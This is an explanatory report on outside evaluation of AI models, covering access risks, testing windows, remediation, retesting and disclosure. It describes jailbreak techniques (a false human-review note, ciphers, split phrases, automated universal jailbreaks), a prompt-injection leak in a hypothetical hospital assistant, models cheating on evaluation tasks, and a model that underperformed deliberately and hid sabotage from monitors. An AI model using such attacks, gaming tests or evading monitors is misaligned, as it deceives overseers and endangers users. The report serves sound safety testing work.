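The study's examples are real incidents, but few involve evaluators. In the closest one, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The example for access persistence is a folder that an Anthropic contractor had left open to the public, which the study acknowledges was a wrong setting rather than leftover access. The study also acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. A developer who cites it to turn evaluators away would be relying much more on possible incidents than on documented ones.

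### How the risks are rated

The study's access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means it contributes little or only indirectly. A dash marks an unrated combination.

| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
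|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
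| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

The ratings measure how much each kind of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is. They also treat each kind separately, although an evaluator at AL3 would have several at once.

Hurel and colleagues rank write access, the ability to change a model's internals, highest. It has three high ratings in the table and is the only kind of access they also rate high for weaponisation. A jailbreak affects one conversation, but somebody who changes the weights can remove a safeguard or plant a backdoor for every later user, and the developer may not notice.

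That reasoning assumes that the evaluator changes the model other people use, which she rarely needs to do. If the developer gives her a separate copy to fine-tune and deletes it afterwards, her changes don't reach anyone else. Someone could still steal the copy after its refusals have been removed, but this makes the risk much more like that of theft. The study recommends isolated fine-tuning, but as a control against jailbreaks. Its table of controls has no row for model manipulation, which is odd given how much that danger affects the ranking.

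The paper also describes questions and replies, along with test data and results, as carrying the lowest overall risk. Its ratings suggest otherwise, because system settings are the only kind of access with no high rating.

Such inconsistencies are less surprising given how the ratings were produced. The study drew on published research, reported incidents and three online workshops held between October and December 2025, with participants from developers, evaluators, governments and civil society. The workshops and separate consultations involved 39 experts in total. The study describes its ratings as indicative and expects others to revise them. Google supported the work and, as a developer, has an interest in how outsiders judge the risks of opening its models. The study states that its views are not necessarily Google's, and it argues against blanket restrictions, so there is no sign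 that the funding pushed it towards secrecy. Still, a developer and an evaluator who disagree about a particular test should work through the threat themselves before relying on a rating in the matrix.

### Closing the tools after the test

In the table, tools and connections have a high rating for access persistence, which matters to the hospital. To test the appointment assistant, the testers receive keys that let them use its calendar and message store. Those keys may still work after the test ends on 19 March because nobody remembers to cancel them. A thief who finds one on a tester's laptop in June could use it.

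To keep access from outlasting the engagement, Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, backed by a checklist for ending the engagement and a contract that limits access to fixed dates. The hospital can set every key to stop working at 18:00 on 19 March. It should then try one at 18:05, since a system may keep a session open after its key has expired. If the testers return for a retest, the hospital can issue new keys, which is a small nuisance compared with the risk of leaving the old ones active for months.

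Expiry solves only part of the problem. The threat described in this cell is a backdoor in one of the connected tools, which would work without the tester's key. If the testers added a small program to the duplicate's calendar to see whether the assistant would run it, the program will still be there after their accounts are gone. The hospital should therefore delete the whole duplicate and build a new one for the retest. It cannot do that on a live system, so there it would need a list of everything the testers added and someone other than the testers to check that all of it has been removed.

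### Reading the internals inside a secure enclave

For the model company, the more alarming rating is the high risk of theft when evaluators can read the model's internals. An evaluator who can copy the weights can take the whole product. The controls in the study include logging each session, screening the evaluator's staff, using computers from which nobody can export files, and signing contracts that require the destruction of data. The strongest technical measure listed is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment.

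An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer's processor and memory. Programs outside it cannot read what happens inside, and in principle neither can the person who runs the machine. A test could go like this:

1. The evaluator writes a program that examines the model, and both sides agree on what results may leave the enclave.
2. The enclave loads the program. The processor then produces a signed fingerprint of it, which lets both sides confirm that it is the program they agreed on.
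3. The developer releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the key works only inside an enclave with that fingerprint.
4. The program runs the tests and sends out only the agreed results, such as one suspicion score for each transcript.

The evaluator learns what the activations reveal but never holds the weights. She can also protect her test questions by encrypting them in the same way, so the developer cannot read them and train the next model to pass.

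Enclaves have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues caution that tools of this kind need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Even the results the parties agreed to release can reveal confidential information about the model. Researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's architecture from log-probabilities alone, so the developer will want to limit how many numbers the enclave releases. An enclave also suits an evaluator who already knows what to look for. If she notices something strange halfway through, she has to write a new program and get the developer to approve it, whereas someone working at the developer's offices could investigate it directly.

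The lie detection experiments suggest that evaluators could ask for less access. Most of the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, so a developer could start by letting the program read only that layer. The evaluator should reserve the right to ask for more, because Mistral was an exception and the probes did badly on unfamiliar lies. But a developer that would never hand over its weights might well let a program it has inspected read one layer on a machine the developer owns.

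## Time: notice, preparation and the evaluation window

Access is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to use it. Charnock and colleagues argue that if a developer allows only a few days, evaluators are unlikely to get through extra background documents, however revealing. Similarly, a full list of tool permissions won't help the hospital's testers much if their accounts close the next morning.

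### Where the days go

"Two weeks of testing" can mean ten days of attacks or two, depending on what else has to happen in that time. It helps to separate four periods:

- Lead time runs from the request to the start of the test. For the hospital, this is when lawyers settle the contract, the model company and the cloud company give written permission, someone checks the testers' backgrounds, and engineers build the duplicate.
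- Set-up time is what the testers need before their first usable run. They log in, adapt their tools to the assistant and check that the firewall really blocks outside addresses.
- The evaluation window is the whole period in which the testers can work on the system. It has to hold the runs, the repeats of runs that broke for uninteresting reasons, and usually some of the analysis.
- Repair time is what remains between the findings and the release.

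Set-up often uses up part of the window, because testers can't connect their tools to a system they can't reach yet.

METR published an unusually exact timeline of its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It received an early version on 4 November 2025. The next day it got access to that version's written reasoning and sent OpenAI questions about the model and the company. It received a newer version on 7 November and answers to the most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the newer version was final. The next day OpenAI said that a bug might have affected this version and that METR should ideally repeat its runs. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published the report on 19 November.

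METR describes the evaluation window as two weeks. But all the results in its report date from after the bug warning, except those it labels as coming from an early version. METR therefore had about two days to produce the main results for its draft, and at most a week for the published ones.

Adjusting the test setup and checking runs for cheating also took time. OpenAI's interface lacked a setting that METR's agent software normally uses, so each action used more text and METR had to raise its budget for each attempt. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff who read them decided that 14 were real. METR measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Counting the 14 runs as failures cut that figure from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

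Cheating did far more damage to the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) estimated 11 hours with the cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. Excluding the runs left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. A longer window would have helped only if METR had used it to rewrite the tasks, since the model would probably have cheated again on the old ones.

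### Twenty business days, and what evaluators got

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers that sign it to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Outside evaluators must get adequate time on the same terms as the developer's own staff.

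The figure is only an example, so a developer can argue that a particular test needs less time. It also has to cover all the work from design to analysis, so an evaluator who spends a week building tests and a week reading results has ten days left to run the tests.

The evaluation window does not include lead time. The Code suggests a 20-business-day public call as one way to find evaluators. A developer that held such a call and then allowed the full window would need eight weeks, plus any time for contracts or repairs.

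Charnock and colleagues apply the 20 days even to AL1, their lowest level of access. But they also describe evaluators at that level as having minimal time and no chance to repeat tests or design new ones. Twenty days should be enough to do both. The description is closer to what evaluators have had in practice, since the paper reports that outside evaluators got one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

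The dates below for later Claude models come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a commentator's compilation that draws on Anthropic's system cards. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's complaint that it tested OpenAI's o3 quickly, with only simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

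| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | Access to an earlier version one week before release | METR |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR | "A relatively short time" | TechCrunch |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access from 22 September | miclchen |
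| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks, from 4 November | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | Eight days, from 13 November | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of red teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 | AISI | None before release | Ticong |

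None of these windows reaches 20 business days. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come closest, at about half.

Three models are too few to establish a trend, though AISI's time with Anthropic's models seems to shrink from eight days to three and then to none. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the time it missed Mythos 5.1. The table also depends on who chose to publish. For example, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the access METR received in some detail, but not how long METR had.

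Most of these tests took place when a developer risked little by offering evaluators less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could not take enforcement action, such as demanding access to a model or ordering its recall, until 2 August 2026. Only the Mythos 5.1 case clearly came after that date.

The time left for repairs was even shorter. AISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days, from one Thursday to the next, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. If AISI had found something serious on its last day, Anthropic would have had one working day and a weekend to fix it or postpone the release. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting findings as they go, but a tester with only a week often has little to report until the end.

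### How many runs fit into a window

Suppose the hospital's testers keep sending the assistant hidden instructions to reveal another patient's messages, and it never does. They want to know how high the failure rate could still be.

If each run has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

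The hospital's scope allows one attacking agent at a time, with a person watching and the duplicate's memory wiped before each run. If a run takes 15 minutes, testers can do 40 in a ten-hour day. Set-up takes four days in this example, and the table compares testers who set up during the window with testers who finish setting up beforehand.

| Window | Runs, with set-up inside the window | Upper bound | Runs, with set-up done beforehand | Upper bound |
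|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | None | 120 | 2.5% |
| 5 days | 40 | 7.5% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 10 days | 240 | 1.3% | 400 | 0.8% |
| 20 days | 640 | 0.5% | 800 | 0.4% |

If set-up takes place inside the window, four days of preparation leave 16 days for runs in a 20-day window and one day in a five-day window, so the longer window allows 16 times as many runs. The hospital's own dates, 8 to 19 March, include ten working days, which gives a bound of about 1.3 per cent. Testers with three working days, which is what AISI reportedly had for Claude Opus 4.6, would run out of time before starting any runs.

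Preparing in advance helps most when the evaluation window is shortest. It cuts the bound for a five-day window from 7.5 to 1.5 per cent without moving the release date, but barely changes the result for a 20-day window.

These bounds rest on generous assumptions. One is that the runs are independent and have the same chance of failure. If the testers send ten messages 64 times each, and each message either always causes a failure or never does, they have ten results rather than 640, and the bound is about 26 per cent. The bounds also assume that the testers notice every failure. If they miss half, the true bound is twice as high. Another assumption is that the assistant doesn't change between the test and its use by patients. The table also leaves no time for analysis. Spending five days of the 20-day window reading logs would reduce 640 runs to 440.

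Forty runs a day is also slow. An evaluator who can send thousands of text prompts in parallel could reach a low bound in an afternoon and would spend most of her days designing attacks and reading replies.

A low bound on the failure rate can still leave a high risk when attackers can keep trying. If the assistant failed on average once in 200 attempts, someone who tried 500 times would have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

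More important, the bound applies only to the kind of attack the testers used, and an attacker can choose another. After 640 clean runs with instructions hidden in patients' messages, the testers still have no bound for instructions hidden in a scanned letter, or split across several messages that each look harmless.

Halving the 0.5 per cent bound would take another 16 days of the same runs, and most testers would learn more by using those days to invent a different attack. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests, so they rely on existing tools and public benchmarks. A short window therefore tends to limit them to known attacks, which the developer may well have tried too.

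### The case for short windows

Developers have reason to keep evaluation windows short because long ones can delay releases. If the 20 working days start only when the final model is ready, its release slips by four weeks. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at intervals of eight to ten weeks, so a four-week delay would be 40 to 50 percent of the time between releases.

Testing also takes staff time. Someone has to answer the evaluators' questions, monitor their access and fix what breaks, and the people who do this are busy in the last weeks before a release.

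Evaluators share the objection that the model may change during the test. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the version evaluators receive at the start of a 20-business-day window may differ too much from the one customers get. In a short test at the very end, evaluators at least examine something close to the final product.

Testing an early checkpoint can ease time limits, because what evaluators learn about their own tests can still be useful after the model changes. METR read through failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven tasks as problematic, for example because the instructions were ambiguous. Leaving those tasks out raised its time-horizon estimate for the final version from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

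Findings about the model itself carry over less well from early versions to the final one. Attacks that work on an early version are worth trying first on the final version, but those that fail early on may succeed later. Evaluators should therefore use early versions for set-up and exploration, and leave enough days to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

Signing agreements in advance can cut much of the lead time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, to reduce negotiation, and a single contact person at the developer. For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for outside assessors and updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire, which should have saved both sides some work. The hospital could sign a one-year contract and have the model company approve the testers' accounts for the same period. Each new test would then need a date and a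 scope, without further contract negotiation.

Evaluators can also repeat tests after release, when nobody is waiting for them to finish. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists evaluations of several DeepSeek models that METR ran without DeepSeek's involvement. It also lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October, each much longer than any window in the table above.

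The drawback is that attackers can start on release day too. A developer that hosts its own model can still add a filter or withdraw the model, but one that releases the weights cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. For gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights, outsiders spent several weeks reviewing the company's own worst-case tests. This was a weaker check than running new experiments, but it came early enough for OpenAI to change its final method in response.

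A few days may be enough to evaluate a minor update if the evaluators have tested the previous version and their tools already work, but a model with substantially new abilities needs longer. Most of the developers' objections are about when the window starts, and early access and advance contracts can largely resolve them. The expense of staff time remains, but it is small compared with the cost of building such a model.

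### The timetable for banks

The EU gives testers of banks much longer. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), authorities select financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. The testers imitate the attackers a bank is most likely to face and work on its live systems. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test. Commission Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 sets the timetable:

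| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| First documents, including a project plan | Within three months of the authority's notice |
| Detailed scope | Within six months of the notice |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers' report | Within four weeks of the end of active testing |
| Defenders' report, and a joint replay of the attack | Within ten weeks of the end of active testing |

Twelve weeks is 60 business days, three times the Code's example. Much of the difference comes from secrecy. Testers who want to go unnoticed have to move slowly and may wait days for an employee to open a file, whereas evaluators of an unreleased model don't need to hide their work.

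The full bank timetable, with 12 weeks of attacks and 10 weeks of follow-up, would also be too slow for most models. A test that began on the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have been under way when Opus 4.6 came out. The timetable suits the hospital better, because the assistant is already in use and no release date is approaching, although a test of one assistant on a duplicate hardly needs three months.

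AI developers could usefully copy DORA's rule that only active testing counts towards the 12-week minimum. Preparation and reporting have their own time, so a bank cannot count weeks spent writing the scope. The Code's 20 days, by contrast, have to cover everything from designing the tests to analysing the results.

The hospital can put the same idea into its contract. The window would open with the testers' first valid run instead of when they receive their passwords, and each day lost to a faulty duplicate or a changed model would extend it by a day. Under that rule, METR's window would have restarted when OpenAI warned of a bug on 12 November.

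## Remediation: repair, retest and disclosure

When the evaluation window closes on 19 March, the hospital's live assistant is still answering patients, and it probably has every flaw the testers found in the duplicate. Suppose they found a serious one. While logged in as one fictitious patient, they sent a message containing a hidden instruction, and in 12 of 40 attempts the assistant replied with the other fictitious patient's messages.

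### From report to repair

The hospital first has to reproduce the attack. The testers should hand over the exact message, the model version, the assistant's settings, the contents of its memory and the number of attempts, because changing any of these could change the result. An engineer who sends the message five times without success might dismiss the finding as a mistake. But if the true success rate is 12 in 40, five attempts would all fail about one time in six. The chance of ten straight failures is about 3 per cent.

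The hospital then decides how serious the flaw is. This one is urgent because it exposes medical messages and any patient with a login could exploit it.

Developers have begun to rate jailbreaks differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since drafted a similar scale with four scores from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the gain in capability limits the overall rating, and the Forum advises against relying on the draft while it takes comments until 21 December.

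The hospital's finding would probably score zero for capability gain, because the assistant needs no hacking skill to open messages that its account can already read. A flaw that scores zero on this scale can still be harmful, and its owner should handle it under ordinary security ratings, which suit the hospital's finding.

Ratings based on capability gain also go out of date. SecurityBrief UK reports Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that could find the flaw before it became public would have given attackers a major advantage, but the same ability gives them none today because ordinary scanners can also find it.

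The next step is to assign each cause to a party that can repair it:

| Weakness | Who can repair it | Repair | What the hospital can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's account can open every patient's messages | Hospital | Limit each session to the patient who has logged in | Cut the assistant off from stored messages |
| The assistant can cancel visits without asking | Hospital | Make the patient confirm on a separate screen | Have staff approve cancellations |
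| The assistant's standing instructions contain a password | Hospital | Remove the password and change it | Disable the account it opens |
| The model obeys instructions buried in messages | Model company | Retrain the model or improve its filters | Reduce what the assistant can reach, add a filter, or try another model |
| One customer's server can reach another's | Cloud company | Repair the barrier | Move the patient data elsewhere |

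The leak in this example has two causes, and the hospital can repair the more important one itself. The assistant currently opens the message store with a single account that can read every message. When a patient logs in, the store could instead issue a temporary key that gives access only to that patient's messages. The store would then reject requests for other patients' messages, even if an attacker manipulates the model into requesting them.

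The model would still follow buried instructions, and a hidden line in a scanned letter might make it cancel the visit of the patient who uploaded the letter. Adding a standing instruction to ignore such commands takes almost no effort, but the model may not follow it. Requiring confirmation outside the chat is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model. The hospital should also send the evidence to the model's developer and ask for a repair date.

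### Why a model is harder to repair than code

Developers usually have to repair a model's behaviour indirectly, by training it on more examples or putting filters around it, because they can't identify the weights that make it obey an instruction hidden in its input. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a flaw to a few lines. If a page shows records without checking who requested them, she adds the check, and the same unauthorised request then fails every time. Her patch can be incomplete or cause new faults, but she can read the code to find out why.

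Both methods tend to make an attack less likely to work, but they don't rule it out. An attacker whose message stops working can translate it, encode it or split it into harmless-looking pieces. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*, OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved and compares it to scams on the web.

Retraining can also make a model worse at something else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes extra training meant to improve the model in areas of biology where its predecessors had refused too little or too much. On OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused about 1 per cent of harmless requests, down from 8 per cent for GPT-5.5. But it gave unsafe answers to 5.7 per cent of the most dangerous requests, up from 4.2 per cent. The two models differ in many other ways, so the extra training may not have caused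 the rise. These figures also exclude the effect of the filters that protect the product.

A filter also blocks some harmless messages. If the hospital's patients send 2,000 messages a day and a new filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, 20 messages a day go unanswered. Some of those patients will phone the hospital, and others may give up on booking.

### The institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

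The fullest public accounts of outsiders finding weaknesses and developers fixing them describe work by CAISI and the UK's AISI in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) appeared on the same day that September.

| | CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | AISI and OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Both institutes and Anthropic's filters |
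|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2025 | From May 2025, through two product releases | About a year |
| Access | Early access, then the released product | Prototype safeguards, models without some refusals, internal policy, the safety monitor's reasoning | Prototype filters, models with and without protection, design documents, filter scores |
| Weaknesses | Two software flaws that worked in combination with agent hijacking | More than a dozen reported vulnerabilities | Prompt injection, disguised requests and universal jailbreaks |
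| Published success rate | About 50% | None | None |
| Published repair time | One business day | None | None |

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is the only one with published figures. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. The repair was probably quick largely because part of the attack was conventional, and blocking any one step stops the whole attack. The agent could still have been vulnerable to hijacking by other means. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI repeated the attack after the repair.

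AISI's team spent months working on biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many different prohibited requests. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would attack again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's findings.

The repairs varied with the cause. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses by changing the product's engineering and others by correcting how it enforced its policies. It also further trained some of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful material. Some weaknesses were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system.

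OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's testers and shown them the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers would not have seen. This helped AISI find weaknesses faster, but it also means some of its attacks would have been much harder for an outsider. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Developing a universal attack by then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

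The institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. One simple attack got past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Other attacks hid requests in ciphers or broke a harmful phrase into innocent-looking parts. The testers also built a system that kept refining a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

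Anthropic patched the weakness behind the false notes. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised whole exchanges, the company redesigned the safeguards to address that kind of attack rather than just block the one example. A redesign takes longer, but attackers can't get around it just by changing a few words. Anthropic doesn't report success rates for any of these attacks before or after repair, so readers can't tell how well the redesign worked.

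The institutes published little about this work themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave UK AISI in-depth access. Both statements refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The public therefore has good evidence that the institutes found real weaknesses and that the companies responded, but must rely on the companies' own accounts of how quickly and how well they did so.

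### Repairs in 2026

OpenAI says it mitigated all the findings from one group of testers before launching GPT-5.6. The group consisted of four private organisations, which attacked the model's safeguards for more than a month from 3 June 2026.

OpenAI's work with AISI shows that such a rate can mean little. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate each one that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. A developer can fix every reported jailbreak and still have a model that skilled testers can break quickly. The ease of these attacks does not prove that OpenAI's safeguards had got worse since 2025, because the earlier work concerned biology and a different model.

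OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on a set of software vulnerability tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10 per cent of the time at first, which fell to zero after further repairs. These are the company's own figures, and they concern one attack.

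The most public repair of the year was to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June with strong restrictions on cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

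Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often, and The Decoder noted that programmers would be the ones affected.

Anthropic considers the finding minor. It says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, users lost the model for almost three weeks and got a more obstructive filter for little extra safety. The company had a strong interest in this conclusion, and the severity criteria it proposed in the same post would support it. But outsiders who have the Amazon report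 can check its comparison with other models.

### What a retest has to measure

Repeating the original message is only the start of a retest. If the hospital's testers send it 40 more times without a leak, the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to about 7.5 per cent, and that bound covers only the one message. A useful retest covers four questions:

| Question | What the testers do | What they record |
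|---|---|---|
| Does the original attack still work? | Repeat it under the same conditions as before | Successes and attempts, before and after the repair |
| Does a related attack work? | Reword it, translate it, encode it, or hide it in a document | The result for each version, and the time spent looking |
| Did the repair break anything? | Send ordinary booking requests and repeat attacks from earlier tests | Wrong refusals, and old attacks that work again |
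| Which protection stopped the attack? | Switch off the filter on the duplicate and try again | Whether the access limits hold without it |

The last question matters because a filter that catches every test message would hide a failure of the new limits on the message store.

A lower success rate can overstate the improvement, because attackers can keep trying. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests reporting the expected cost of a successful attack where testers can measure it. Suppose the hospital had added only a filter, which cut the success rate from 30 to 5 per cent, and each attempt cost ten cents. The average cost of a successful attack would rise from about 33 cents to two dollars, which would hardly deter anyone.

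Testers should also have the tools a determined attacker would have. In an earlier test of GPT-5.5, AISI built software that automatically applied a jailbreak across a long series of requests. Retesting with the jailbreak pasted in by hand could have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. OpenAI recommends that reports of safeguard tests state the configuration, the method of attack and the budget, so readers can judge what a clean result means.

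*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that the non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. Finding one in xAI's Grok 4.5 cost about $58. AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours, but it had seen the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had also worked on AISI's findings before FAR.AI published its results. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and passing it shows that a model resists known techniques.

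Developers can keep old attacks and run them against every new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company does this with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. On its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The hospital should keep its own collection and run it whenever the model changes, because the model company doesn't know how the calendar and message store behave.

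Sometimes switching to a different model would help more than another repair. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports figures from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, on how often prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks. The rates range from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan did not test the hospital's assistant, so its ranking is only a reason to try another model on the duplicate.

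### When to publish

Security researchers who report a software flaw commonly give the owner 90 days before they publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made this deadline well known. If the owner has not issued a patch by then, the team publishes anyway. If the owner issues a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. Other bodies use different periods, and CERT/CC's default has been 45 days.

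A fixed disclosure date puts pressure on an owner who would otherwise keep postponing the repair. It also means customers eventually hear about the danger. If the model company kept quiet about buried instructions, the hospital might keep connecting its assistant to more records.

The argument is weaker where no full repair exists. After a software patch, publication mainly endangers people who haven't installed it. A jailbreak may still work on the 90th day, and anyone can copy it once it is published. Even if the developer has blocked the published version, the explanation could help an attacker find a variant. Keeping the method secret for longer does not remove this danger, because attackers can discover it themselves.

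AI developers have mostly avoided fixed disclosure dates. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticises most of them for excluding jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It praises Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, under which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and can tell other affected developers. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, which allows a reasonable delay but could also lead to long disputes over what is reasonable.

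Evaluators under contract have less freedom to publish. The contract excerpts OpenAI has released set no deadline for the company to approve or reject a publication. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. That is eight times the usual deadline for disclosing software vulnerabilities, and long enough for several newer models to replace the one tested.

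A better rule would set separate dates for publishing the warning and the attack method. After 90 days, the evaluator could publish the kind of weakness, the systems affected, the success rates before and after repair, and what customers can do to protect themselves. The working attack could stay private as long as it endangers people, with regular reviews by someone outside the developer. Skilled attackers would learn something from the warning alone, but developers already accept some of that risk. Anthropic's 2025 post, for example, described several kinds of attack without giving a usable prompt.

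The hospital's access flaw doesn't need special treatment, because the hospital can repair it completely and 90 days is ample time to do so. The hospital's contract with the testers should set that deadline before anyone knows what they will find.

### Releasing a model with an open finding

Developers would probably never release a model if they had to eliminate every possible jailbreak first, so someone has to decide which remaining weaknesses are acceptable. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI made that decision itself, after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. It launched the model even though AISI expected further jailbreaks.

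OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra with a weakness it had acknowledged. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI said these results came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. That may justify the release, and customers are better off knowing about the weakness, but OpenAI itself judged the risk acceptable and stood to profit from the launch.

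Governments can sometimes overrule a developer. The US government did so with Fable 5, and the European Commission can now order recalls. But the Fable 5 case is a poor model for such decisions because the industry had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. This would let them raise objections before customers depend on a model, but it would not give them a veto.

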